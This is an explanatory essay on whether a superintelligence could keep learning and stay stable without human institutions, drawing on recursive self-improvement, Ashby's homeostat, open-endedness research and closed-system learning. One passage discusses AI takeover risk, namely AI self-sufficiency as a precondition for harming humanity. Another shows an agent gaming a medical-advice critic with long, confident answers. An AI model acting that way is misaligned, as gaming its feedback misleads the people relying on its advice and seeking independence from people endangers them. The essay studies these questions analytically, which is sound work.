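# Could a Superintelligence Keep Learning and Hold Together Without Human Institutions?

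## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built one yet, and people who expect one disagree about whether it would still need the human world that produced it. That world includes the scientists who check its results, the courts and markets that settle disputes over its work, and the mines, factories and power stations that produce and power its hardware.

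One side holds that a system this capable could adapt to anything, including the loss of its makers. The physicist Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups far larger and more effective than any human group, and so could replace companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that today's models learn mostly from human data and are limited by it, whereas a system that set and solved its own problems could go past those limits, perhaps even making its own scientific discoveries.

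The other side expects such a system to stall, drift, split or break down. It would stall if it ran out of new things to learn from. It would drift if repeated changes to itself altered its aims or judgement and nobody outside noticed. It might split if its many copies disagreed and had no way to settle it, or break down if its chips wore out faster than they were replaced. Some of this case is mathematical. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, credits the sceptics with the strongest formal results in that literature, including the claim that a model training on its own output, with no signal from outside, gets worse instead of rapidly improving.

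An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that coordinates many agents, settles their disputes and corrects their errors. Courts, markets and scientific review are examples. The agents need not be human, so a world without human institutions might still have institutions if AI systems built and maintained their own.

A closed system is one that receives no data, feedback or correction from outside itself. A system without human institutions can still be open. For example, a superintelligence with telescopes and chemistry benches could still discover its errors through experiments after all humans had died. A chatbot that trains only on its own transcripts is closed with respect to learning, even if it operates inside a busy company. A proof that closed systems deteriorate therefore does not by itself show that an AI without people would deteriorate.

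### Improving, and improving without limit

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at improving itself further. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it would design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Many quotations drop this proviso, but *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* keeps it.

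That is a reason to expect each improvement to lead to further ones, but it leaves open where, or whether, the process stops. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an example of self-improvement that does stop. A program that makes other programs run faster can also optimise its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the next by 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The gains shrink because each pass leaves fewer improvements to find, even though the optimiser is better each time.

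Suppose each round of improvement gains a fixed multiple r of what the previous round gained, and the first round gains g. If r is below 1, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r). If g is 20 percentage points and r is 0.15, the ratio between the gains from the program's first two passes, the ceiling is about 23.5 points. Improvement is unlimited only if r stays at 1 or above. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the explosion argument Yampolskiy summarises, has to make a similar assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Yampolskiy defines recursive improvement as getting better at getting better, which in theory escapes diminishing returns. But he leaves open whether the number of significant improvements is infinite, and whether the process could run in isolation or would need the internet, people and other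 AIs.

In 2015 he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. Engineers now routinely build parts of that loop. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran all the post-training of a language model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text. Over four rounds and several weeks, the system proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. But people had fixed the system's objective and the range of things it could try.

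Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on that last detail. What they call bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that decides whether one version is better than another. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria for improvement, so no external evaluator stays fixed. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of the bounded kind. They conclude that a system that revises its own internals can be called "recursively self-improving", but that "unboundedly self-improving" is a separate claim. This conclusion relies on a computability theorem with its own modelling assumptions, so it is not definitive. But anyone who argues from "AI now improves AI" to "AI will improve without end" needs a further argument that the improvement is unbounded.

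### Four meanings of "remain stable"

The word "stable" causes trouble of its own, because it can refer to at least four conditions:

- Continued learning: the system goes on gaining knowledge and skill and does not level off.
- Unity: it keeps its goals, and it stays a single agent or a coordinated group.
- Self-correction: it finds its errors and settles conflicts among its parts or copies.
- Upkeep: its chips, power supply and factories keep running.

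An argument for one of these does not establish another, and sometimes it counts against another. A program that has optimised itself until further passes change nothing will never drift, but for the same reason it has stopped learning. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) defines an open-ended intelligence (roughly, one that never runs out of new things to learn) as an endless succession of finite frameworks, each stable for a while, in which the system keeps transforming its own goals. Anyone who accepts this definition cannot offer endless learning as evidence that the system's goals will last. The definition is open to dispute, since a system might in principle learn for ever in the service of one fixed aim.

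Aguirre's point about huge, fast aggregates has the same gap. Speed and size help with learning but don't obviously help with self-correction, and a larger aggregate presumably has more internal conflicts to resolve.

It is even clearer that an intelligent system may be unable to maintain itself. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) discusses AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour or advice, and points out that having the ability is not enough. If people went on building and repairing the power plants and then all died, a brilliant AI might fail to get robots built and deployed before the grid went down, though she adds that it might also find some creative way out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about stories of AI catastrophe, that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically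 support the rest.

### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that kept rewriting itself yet stayed stable. His account of it is still the clearest statement of what must be true for the optimists to be right.

Ashby called a system ultrastable if it reorganises itself whenever an essential variable leaves its safe range, and stops reorganising when the variable stays inside. An essential variable is a quantity the system must keep within limits to survive, such as an animal's body temperature. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) explained the difference between ordinary and ultrastable systems with an automatic pilot. An ordinary one, connected correctly to the ailerons, responds to a roll to the right by rolling the plane to the left. If it is connected in reverse, it makes every roll worse and never corrects itself. An ultrastable pilot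 with the same faulty connection would also make the roll worse at first, but once the tilt passed a set limit, it would keep changing its own connections until it found one that levelled the plane. *Ultrastable System*, a later definition in Principia Cybernetica Web, describes this as two feedback loops. A fast one handles everyday disturbances, and a slow, intermittent one changes how the fast one reacts.

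Ashby's machine, the homeostat, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit moved the other three magnets by sending their units a current that depended on how far its own magnet had swung from the centre. Depending on the settings, the magnets either settled back to the middle or kept swinging outward. When a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved that unit to another of its 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations, and the machine stepped through them, one move every two or three seconds, until it reached one under which the magnets came to rest.

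One of Ashby's tests bears on the dispute about institutions. He tied two of the homeostat's magnets together with a light glass fibre, a complication nobody had thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat lost its balance, stepped its switches and found a new stable arrangement. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new arrangement had relied on the fibre. An AI that developed inside human laboratories, markets and laws could be in the same position. Its stability while they exist would not be evidence of what would happen without them. If they were gone, it would have to search for another stable arrangement, and it might find one, as the homeostat did after the magnets were tied together.

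A system that reorganises itself in search of a workable arrangement can succeed only if one exists and the system finds it in time. Ashby quotes the biologist H. S. Jennings on a microscopic pond organism that tries one reaction after another to escape an irritant and finally gets relief, "provided such a condition exists". On time, Ashby writes that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". In his example, a random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and finding a stable one takes a second on average. Finding a setting that is stable in N different environments at once then takes about 10^(N−1) seconds, which is 100 seconds for three environments and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

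A system can settle far sooner if its parts can settle separately. Suppose it has a thousand variables, each with an even chance of settling in any second. If all thousand must settle in the same second, the average wait is 2^1000 seconds, or about 3 × 10^291 centuries. If they can settle one after another, each holding its place while the next is found, the average wait is 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour. (Ashby printed eight minutes, but the error doesn't affect his point.) This requires that the parts not disturb each other, and Ashby thought that wholly separate parts could not represent a complex organism. He spends the rest of his book looking for something in between.

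An ultrastable system has two weaknesses besides the length of its search. First, it reacts only to the variables it registers. Ashby compares this to a seven-year-old girl born without a sense of pain, whose mother would smell burning flesh and find her leaning against the hot stove. Second, it usually cannot adapt to an environment that can suddenly become lethal without warning, because it learns that a state is dangerous by entering it.

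A superintelligence could model its surroundings, rule out most bad arrangements without trying them, and perhaps foresee a lethal jump. Ashby's figures assume a blind search from a table of random numbers, so they do not apply to it. His conditions still apply, so the claim "It could adapt to anything" is true only where a workable arrangement exists, the system detects that something is wrong, and it finds the arrangement before the damage is fatal.

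### Why the answer matters

Much of the concern about catastrophic risk from AI depends on whether the AI would still need people. An AI that needs human workers, suppliers and courts to keep running has a practical reason to preserve them, as long as its goals require it to exist. Once it no longer needs them, only its values or outside control would prevent harm. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the extreme case, in which AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. Needing people provides only limited protection, because an AI could wrongly believe it no longer needed them and act on that belief. It could also need workers without needing them to be free. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that full self-sufficiency is near, grants that an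 AI could in theory run a whole society well before then, making all the high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. He thinks that would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse.

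## What open-endedness is and why a superintelligence is said to need it

A superintelligence that outlived human institutions would have to keep learning, if only to deal with problems its makers never met. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things and never settles into repetition. The usual example is life on Earth, which began with something like a single bacterium, has since produced photosynthesis, flight and brains, and shows no sign of stopping. The term came into AI from artificial life, a field in which researchers build populations of digital creatures and let them evolve. They have been trying to reproduce nature's inventiveness for more than thirty years, but most of their simulated worlds stop producing anything new quite quickly.

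### From fossils to digital creatures

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to measure whether a world has stopped producing useful new kinds of organism. They gave every genotype in a simulation, and every family of organisms in the fossil record, a counter that rose for as long as the genotype or family survived. From these counters they calculated how many kinds exist at once, how long those kinds have lasted on average, and how much of the activity comes from new kinds that have survived long enough to suggest they are useful. To separate usefulness from luck, they also ran a "neutral shadow" of the simulation, in which births and deaths happened at the same moments but parents were picked at random.

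In the fossil record of roughly the last 540 million years, diversity kept growing and useful new families kept appearing. Bedau and colleagues call this pattern unbounded evolutionary activity. They did not find it in Echo, a simulated ecology whose agents fight, trade and mate.

Others set out to build worlds that would pass the test. Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, reported that a world called Geb passed. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, got a similar result with much simpler models. One is a grid of 65,536 squares, each holding a "host" with a fixed string of 32 bits. "Parasites" spread from a single square by matching the hosts' strings. Diversity rose until Maley stopped the run with half the grid full. He concluded that the model showed unbounded activity, provided its trends continued, but called the success of his models "underwhelming".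 Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, make the same complaint about the worlds that scored well, writing that anyone watching them saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and not much else.

So what does nature have that these worlds lack? Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that they think any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

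1. Individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they can reproduce. On Earth the test is building a working reproductive apparatus. This stops the population from sliding into triviality.
2. New individuals must create new ways of passing the test. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world, because no designer could foresee every opportunity and assign it to them.
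4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may limit how large and complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley also built a world to test the conditions. Its creatures, the Chromarians, each get one attempt to plant themselves in a spot whose colours match their own, and those that succeed may reproduce. A planted creature adds its colours to the landscape, which creates new spots for later creatures. When Soros and Stanley removed one of the four conditions, the world stagnated. This was only one experiment in an unusual world, and the conditions are still hypotheses. By 2017 Stanley had loosened the third condition.

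The second condition matters most for a machine left to itself. Stanley and colleagues illustrate it with novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates for being different from earlier ones, regardless of whether they are better. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced better walkers on average than selecting directly for walking ability did. But there are only so many interesting ways to walk, and within days the search stops finding new ones. A cleverer searcher would exhaust them sooner. Stanley and colleagues conclude that the highest level of open-endedness requires new problems as well as new solutions. They also suggest that open-endedness might be a route to AI, perhaps the only one, since evolution produced human intelligence that way.

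### A definition with an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned that suggestion into a claim about superintelligence. They work at Google DeepMind, and their definition drops the requirement that anything evolves. It has four ingredients:

- A system produces a sequence of artifacts, numbered in order. These could be aircraft designs, the papers of a research lab, or successive versions of a Go program.
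- An observer watches the artifacts and keeps a statistical model that predicts future ones.
- The observer's loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Write ℓ(t, T) for the average loss on artifact T when the observer has seen only the first t artifacts.
- The average covers any randomness in the system, as if the observer could watch many identical copies of it.

The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stopped learning at time t would therefore always encounter later artifacts that were harder to predict. The system is learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, so seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable for that observer.

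Hughes and colleagues use the example of a student reading another lab's papers. Maxwell's equations are surprising to a student who knows only Newton's mechanics, and quantum mechanics is more so, so the sequence of papers is novel. The sequence is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student anticipate the next one.

The definition requires both novelty and learnability, and two imaginary televisions illustrate why. One shows uniform random static. An observer can gradually learn the statistics of the static, but after that no later frame is harder to predict than any other, so there is no continuing novelty. On the other television, someone keeps switching to a new, arbitrarily chosen kind of static. Each switch is a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. If the definition required only novelty, this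 second television would count as open-ended.

The observer's choice of loss determines what makes an artifact interesting, so the definition has no separate term for it. For example, a student who reads for the method and ignores the font has, in effect, a loss that depends on the method. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent its own, and call the system open-ended because of them.

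Taken literally, learnability is also very demanding. Each further artifact has to improve predictions of every future one, so a single irrelevant paper from the lab would violate the requirement. The authors suggest a weaker version in which seeing more artifacts is merely unlikely to make predictions worse.

### Open-ended and still bounded

It is tempting to read "always something less predictable to come" as "growing without limit". A small example shows that this is a mistake. Suppose the loss on artifact T after seeing t artifacts is

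ℓ(t, T) = (T − t)/(T + 1).

Some values:

| Artifacts seen (t) | Loss on artifact 9 | Loss on artifact 99 | Loss on artifact 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.991 |

The loss keeps rising along each row, because the formula equals 1 − (t + 1)/(T + 1) and the fraction being subtracted shrinks as T grows. This makes the system novel. It is also learnable, because the loss falls as t increases down each column and T − t gets smaller. The system is therefore open-ended however long it runs. Yet the loss never reaches 1, and its increases become very small. For an observer who has seen nothing, artifact 999 is only 0.009 harder to predict than artifact 99, and later increases are smaller still.

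A dull system can produce these numbers. Suppose a man tosses a coin every second and steps left or right according to the result, and let artifact T be his position after T tosses. An observer who has seen the first t positions can do no better than guess that he will be where she last saw him, and her squared error then averages T − t. If her loss is the squared error divided by T + 1, she gets exactly the table above. If she doesn't divide, the loss is T − t, which satisfies both conditions and also grows without limit. The man differs from the televisions because his random steps accumulate, so his past positions help predict his future ones.

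Defenders of the definition can reply that nobody has to choose an observer who cares about a drunkard's position. That is fair, but it means that whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on the choice of observer. Bedau's older test was stricter in one respect, since it counted a quantity as unbounded only if it grew at least in proportion to time, but Maley showed that even this test could be satisfied trivially. Stanley and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an algorithm in which mazes and maze-solving robots evolve together. They write that in a billion years it might produce mazes the size of the solar system and robots able to solve them, but they are not sure this would count as open-endedness in the most ambitious sense. So showing that an AI meets the formal conditions would not show that it keeps becoming more capable.

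### Who is watching, and for how long

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design surprising but learn nothing from them. An aerospace student would find the designs both new and instructive. An alien who already knows all of aeronautics would follow them easily and find nothing new.

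AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is a more realistic example. It kept finding strategies that defeated even people who had studied its earlier ones, and people improved by studying it, so for experts it was both novel and learnable. An average player would at some point stop learning from it because its play would become too strange to copy, and an oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would never be surprised by it.

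Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia from easy articles to hard ones will find it open-ended for a long time, but eventually her memory fills up and she starts to forget. Once she has forgotten the definition of a derivative, an article on the chain rule gets harder even though she has read more than before, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues suggest that human technology has avoided this so far because people compress what they know into forms that their collective memory can hold. An artificial observer with a bigger memory could keep learning from a system after people no longer could.

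This is why the definition comes with a time horizon. A system is finitely open-ended, with horizon τ, if both conditions hold for all artifacts up to time τ. It is infinitely open-ended if they hold for every τ. The systems built and measured so far are at best finitely open-ended. AdA, for example, a DeepMind agent trained on simulated tasks, began to level off after about a month. No finite run could demonstrate infinite open-endedness, so showing it would take a proof. People who speak of a superintelligence learning "indefinitely" usually mean infinite open-endedness, but they only have evidence of the finite kind.

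The definition does not require the observer to be human, or even separate from the system. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, so in a sense it both produced and observed its own strategies. A superintelligence without people could likewise be open-ended by its own judgment. It is harder to say whether that judgment would be reliable, and open-endedness alone is no safeguard against blind spots. Researchers have found simple strategies, learnable by amateurs, that beat programs built on the same principles as AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. Hughes and colleagues note that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage. A system could therefore keep making discoveries forever without noticing a gap in what it already knows.

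### Does a superintelligence have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues say yes, and their argument is short. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence can, by definition, carry out a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. Human individuals and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A system that outdoes humans across such a range must therefore be able to do this kind of inventing too.
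4. So any superintelligence must be open-ended.

The weak point is between the first step and the third. "No human can match it" describes a level of performance, and a system can stay at that level without producing anything new. The oracle that knows perfect Go would always beat every human without ever changing a move. One can also imagine a system trained until it outperformed people at medicine, engineering, law and everything else, and then frozen. On the day of the freeze it would fit the definition of superintelligence, but it would not be open-ended for anyone able to model what it had learned.

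A good reply is that "a wide range of tasks" ought to include research. A system that never discovers anything is not better than people at science, and one that stopped learning would fall behind as people continued to learn. This reply supports a weaker version of the argument, in which the superintelligence has to keep inventing for as long as its rivals do, and at least as well. If no people are left to keep ahead of, the definition no longer requires it to invent anything. It might still need to invent to cope with a changing world, but that is a claim about the world and needs a separate argument.

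Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers, mainly because of usefulness and safety. But they accept that once people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended, for them. A superintelligence that advanced beyond human understanding would therefore fail the condition said to be essential to it, unless some other observer took over. Without human institutions, that observer would have to be the system itself or other AIs.

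Besides arguing from definition, the authors predicted that improvement from scaling alone, on passively collected data, would soon plateau and fall short of superintelligence. They argued that discovery is learned by doing it. In principle a model could learn the skill from a suitable dataset, but people seldom write down the false starts and corrections behind an invention. They thought it would be faster to let a system propose hypotheses, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do.

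Models improved quickly through 2025 and 2026 instead of plateauing, but their developers did not rely on passive data alone. From OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 onwards, they added more and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a checker marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. The forecast was about models trained on passive data alone, so it remains untested. The change of method is close to what Hughes and colleagues recommended, which counts somewhat in their favour. It also makes another of their claims out of date, that models of the time could not be open-ended because they trained on fixed datasets. Today's models are still not necessarily open-ended, since a fixed bank of checkable problems can run out too.

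### Deutsch's universal explainer

Hughes and colleagues cite the physicist David Deutsch for the picture of a system that creates and refutes its own explanations. Deutsch makes a much bolder claim than theirs in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they could come to understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch's case rests on the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. Minds are physical, so grasping an explanation is also a computation, and a universal computer could carry it out. Suppose an alien understood a part of physics that people do not. If its advantage were speed or memory, people could make up for it with computers, as they have long made up for weak memories with pencil and paper. Deutsch regards the claim that the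 alien has some other kind of advantage, which no amount of speed or memory could make up for, as an appeal to the supernatural.

If he is right, an AI with the same ability would have no ceiling either. But it would be a person with more speed and memory, not a higher kind of mind than a human one, and that is less than many people mean by superintelligence.

A sceptic can object that running a program doesn't guarantee understanding what it computes. A clerk could work through the alien's thoughts step by step on paper and still not understand them. Deutsch's argument requires that people be able to create the explanation for themselves, and the universality of computation doesn't obviously imply that they can.

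Even if it does, we would still know very little about any particular machine from the claim that there is "no ceiling in principle". The rules of long multiplication work for numbers of any length, but a child with one sheet of paper can multiply only the numbers that fit on it. Every computer has a similar limit, because a fixed amount of memory allows only a fixed number of possible states, however enormous. Deutsch doesn't deny this. He answers that people can always add more memory, and a machine could too, as long as someone or something keeps making the chips. His "no ceiling" therefore depends on an economy that keeps expanding.

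Deutsch's own account of history also suggests that being a universal explainer is not enough to sustain discovery. He holds that people have always been universal explainers, yet for most of their history they discovered almost nothing. He blames static societies, whose customs suppressed new ideas, and credits the change to a tradition of criticism that took hold with the Enlightenment. Such a tradition is very close to an institution. So one can accept everything Deutsch says about the reach of a single mind and still expect a superintelligence without institutions to stagnate, unless it has something that serves the same purpose as organised criticism.

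### A ceiling for any fixed system

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, which appeared in October 2026, argues instead that a fixed system has a ceiling. Five of its seven authors work at the company GaiaLogic.

One of its arguments concerns a system with a single fixed purpose, which also determines what data counts as relevant. If more experience never makes the system worse and its score has an upper limit, the score must converge, and more computing power won't help. The mathematics is sound, but a converging score can keep improving slowly forever, like the loss in the table above.

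The main theorem is about information, which here means the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A million zeros contain hardly any information, since a very short program prints them. A million coin tosses contain about a million bits, because there is usually no shorter way to describe them than to list them all.

Suppose a system passes through a series of frameworks, each a way of describing the world, and each adds, on average, at least c bits that nobody could compute from the frameworks before it. After n steps, the history contains at least c × n bits. But if the system is closed and its rules are fixed and computable, a short program can print the whole history by running the system from its starting state for n steps. The program needs only a description of the system and its starting state, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to state the number n. If that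 description is a million bits long and c is 1, then, ignoring small constants, after about step 1,000,040 the history would have to contain more information than the program that prints it. That is impossible, so no such system can exist.

How much this rules out depends on the assumption about the c bits, which counts as new only what nobody could compute from the past. A closed computable system can't compute that by definition. Much of what people call discovery also fails the test. A short program can print the digits of π without end. AlphaZero, given only the rules of Go, found strategies that surprised the strongest players alive. Everything it found was implicit in the rules, the training program and the random numbers it used. The paper accepts that a short fixed program can keep producing things that look new to an observer inside the process, but replies that the information content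 was fixed at the start, and that a program which lists every possibility has selected none of them. That may not matter much to a finite observer, whose hardware could fail before it finished working out the consequences of what it already has.

The measure also fails in the opposite direction. A Geiger counter wired to the system would supply new, incomputable bits as long as it had a radioactive source. The coin-tossing man would supply them too, but neither would teach the system much. Information in this sense is perhaps necessary for certain kinds of learning, but it is very different from knowledge.

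The paper lists four things that could change and so let the process continue: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself, and the information it receives from outside. Only outside information is clearly beyond the scope of the proof. If a closed program rewrites its own rules by computable steps, the program and all its rewrites are still one fixed system, and the same short description covers it.

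The paper then turns to collectives, because human knowledge long ago outgrew what any one person could hold, but it notes that putting many agents together is not enough. A finite number of finite agents with nothing stored outside them is just a larger finite system, and if its rules are fixed, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A shared external memory with no preset limit on its size, which for people means writing, prevents this repetition. Real storage always has some limit, so this is another ideal that a civilisation can approach only by continuing to build. Unlimited memory also doesn't add information. A computer with an endless tape is still described by its program and the number of steps it has run, so the collective also needs new information from the world.

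The members don't have to be human for any of this, but they do have to differ. If every agent starts from the same state and follows the same deterministic procedure, any one of them can work out what the others will find, so they have nothing to tell each other. Agents also need something in common, or none can use another's findings. A superintelligence made of a million identical copies would be much faster, but it would gain new information from its numbers only if the copies looked at different things.

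## How a learning system can judge its own progress

A superintelligence that judged its own progress would have to tell its improvements from its mistakes without outside correction. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues that an agent in a closed system can in principle master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the real aim, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough memory and computing power. This is a position paper with no experiments.

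### Three conditions for a closed system

A closed system contains an agent, such as a language model, and everything the agent will ever learn from. An outside observer judges how well the agent performs, but her verdicts can't reach it because nothing enters the system. The agent has to learn from a stand-in for her judgment that was there when the system was closed, such as a reward function, a record of people's preferences, or a second model that acts as a critic. Schaul calls this stand-in a proxy.

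Suppose the observer wants an agent that gives good medical advice. Before sealing the box, she puts in a critic that was trained to grade answers on ten thousand that doctors had graded. At first the agent's score and its advice improve together. Then the agent learns that the critic gives long, confident answers higher grades, and its score keeps rising while its advice gets worse. More practice doesn't help, because the agent is practising whatever raises its score. Schaul writes that reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour in response to feedback, but can't correct the feedback. So the critic has to be accurate when the box is sealed and stay accurate as the agent's answers become less like the ones the critic was trained on. Its feedback also has to be frequent and clear enough for the agent to learn from.

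Even accurate feedback can't teach an agent about answers it never gives. A critic might always rank the better of two diagnoses higher, but if the agent calls every cough a cold, the critic never compares "cold" with "pneumonia". An agent that produces its own training data can narrow its experience in this way without detecting it. Model collapse, the loss of variety or accuracy that can occur when models train on earlier models' output, is one form of this problem.

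Schaul mostly sets aside the condition about memory and computing power because he expects both to keep growing. He argues that if the other two conditions hold, only resources limit how far the agent can improve.

When he wrote, no method of training language models met the feedback condition. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but rewards imitation rather than usefulness. Human ratings match what people want, but they come from outside the box. A model that has learned to imitate those ratings fits inside the box, but it has the same weakness as the medical critic.

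The claim about "any capability" is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the proxy being "aligned". Finding a proxy that matches the aim in every situation the agent might reach would already solve a large part of the problem. The claim still has substance because recognising a good answer is often far easier than producing one. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two.

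Another difficulty is that Schaul measures improvement by what an outside observer wants, and if no people are left, there is no such observer. The system could then adopt its proxy as its aim. Its feedback would be perfectly aligned by definition, and it could improve forever by its own standard while getting worse at everything else, including maintaining its power supply.

### Many games and a critic to choose them

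Schaul's proposal concerns agents that work in language, so what they write can become what they read. He calls the process Socratic learning and compares it to a circle of philosophers who debate for thousands of years without ever going outside to look at anything.

To keep the philosophers from repeating themselves without making progress, he borrows the term "language game" from Ludwig Wittgenstein and defines it precisely as a set of rules for an exchange of text between one or more players, with a score for each player at the end. Debates, negotiations and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules can all take this form. A game produces new text and grades it, so it helps with both experience and feedback.

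No single game would stay useful for thousands of years, and nobody knows how to write one scoring rule for everything worth learning. Schaul therefore wants many narrow games, each with a score that people can design reliably, and a higher-level "meta-critic" that selects which to play. The meta-critic only has to judge whether a game has done the agent more good than harm, not grade individual sentences, and it can wait until the agent has played for a while.

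Suppose two copies of a model debate and a judge picks the winner. The copies might learn to be persuasive rather than right. To check, the meta-critic could test them on a few hundred questions with known answers before and after a month of debating, and drop the game if they did worse. This is much easier than inventing a debate with no loopholes. But it works only as long as the meta-critic has questions that resemble the ones that matter and have known answers. Once the agent has moved past those, the meta-critic can't check its progress any better than the critics below it can.

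Schaul goes further and imagines an agent that chooses its own games and writes new ones, since a game is only code. He admits this larger game has no well-defined score and leaves open whether a stand-in such as the agent's rate of learning would keep it broad and aligned. An agent can learn quickly while getting better at something worthless. He expects that people building a real superintelligence would keep checking it and intervening. He also notes the irony of submitting an argument for closed systems to academic reviewers, who are social evaluators, instead of settling it by talking to himself.

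### A closed search for a proof

Schaul's worked example is a search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. According to the conjecture, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single vertical line, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers.

The agent in this example reads and writes mathematics. Its box also contains a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Collection C holds theorems and conjectures. Collection L, which starts empty, is for lemmas, the smaller results that help prove larger ones. The agent earns one point each time the checker accepts a new proof of a statement in C. The observer outside the box wants to know only whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet.

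The agent starts with the easy statements. It adds useful lemmas to L, learns which kinds of lemma it can reuse, and gets better at breaking hard statements into parts. This lets it prove more of C. Eventually it proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

Even here, the points are only a proxy for progress. A false proof earns none, but proving a trivial theorem earns as many as proving the Riemann hypothesis would. If a second proof of the same theorem counts as new, the agent could keep collecting points indefinitely by padding old proofs with useless steps.

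The example also shows that checking a proof is a different problem from finding one. With a perfect checker, a program could in principle find any proof that exists by testing every possible string of symbols in order of length. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and hard proofs are far longer. The limit on new information in closed systems is not an obstacle, because any proof is already implicit in the axioms.

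Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, so he has chosen the easiest case. His example can now be compared with a real one.

### The proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

People set the target. Riemann posed the problem, Alpöge chose to pursue it, and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of it that specialists had checked carefully. A proof checker only tests a proof against the statement it is given, so if someone had written the hypothesis down wrongly, Lean would have accepted a proof of the wrong statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that volunteers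 put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The proof was checked about as rigorously as a proof can be. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepted the entire proof in 28 minutes. Other programmers had written this kernel independently in a different language. Another kernel, con-leche, accepted the proof's 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

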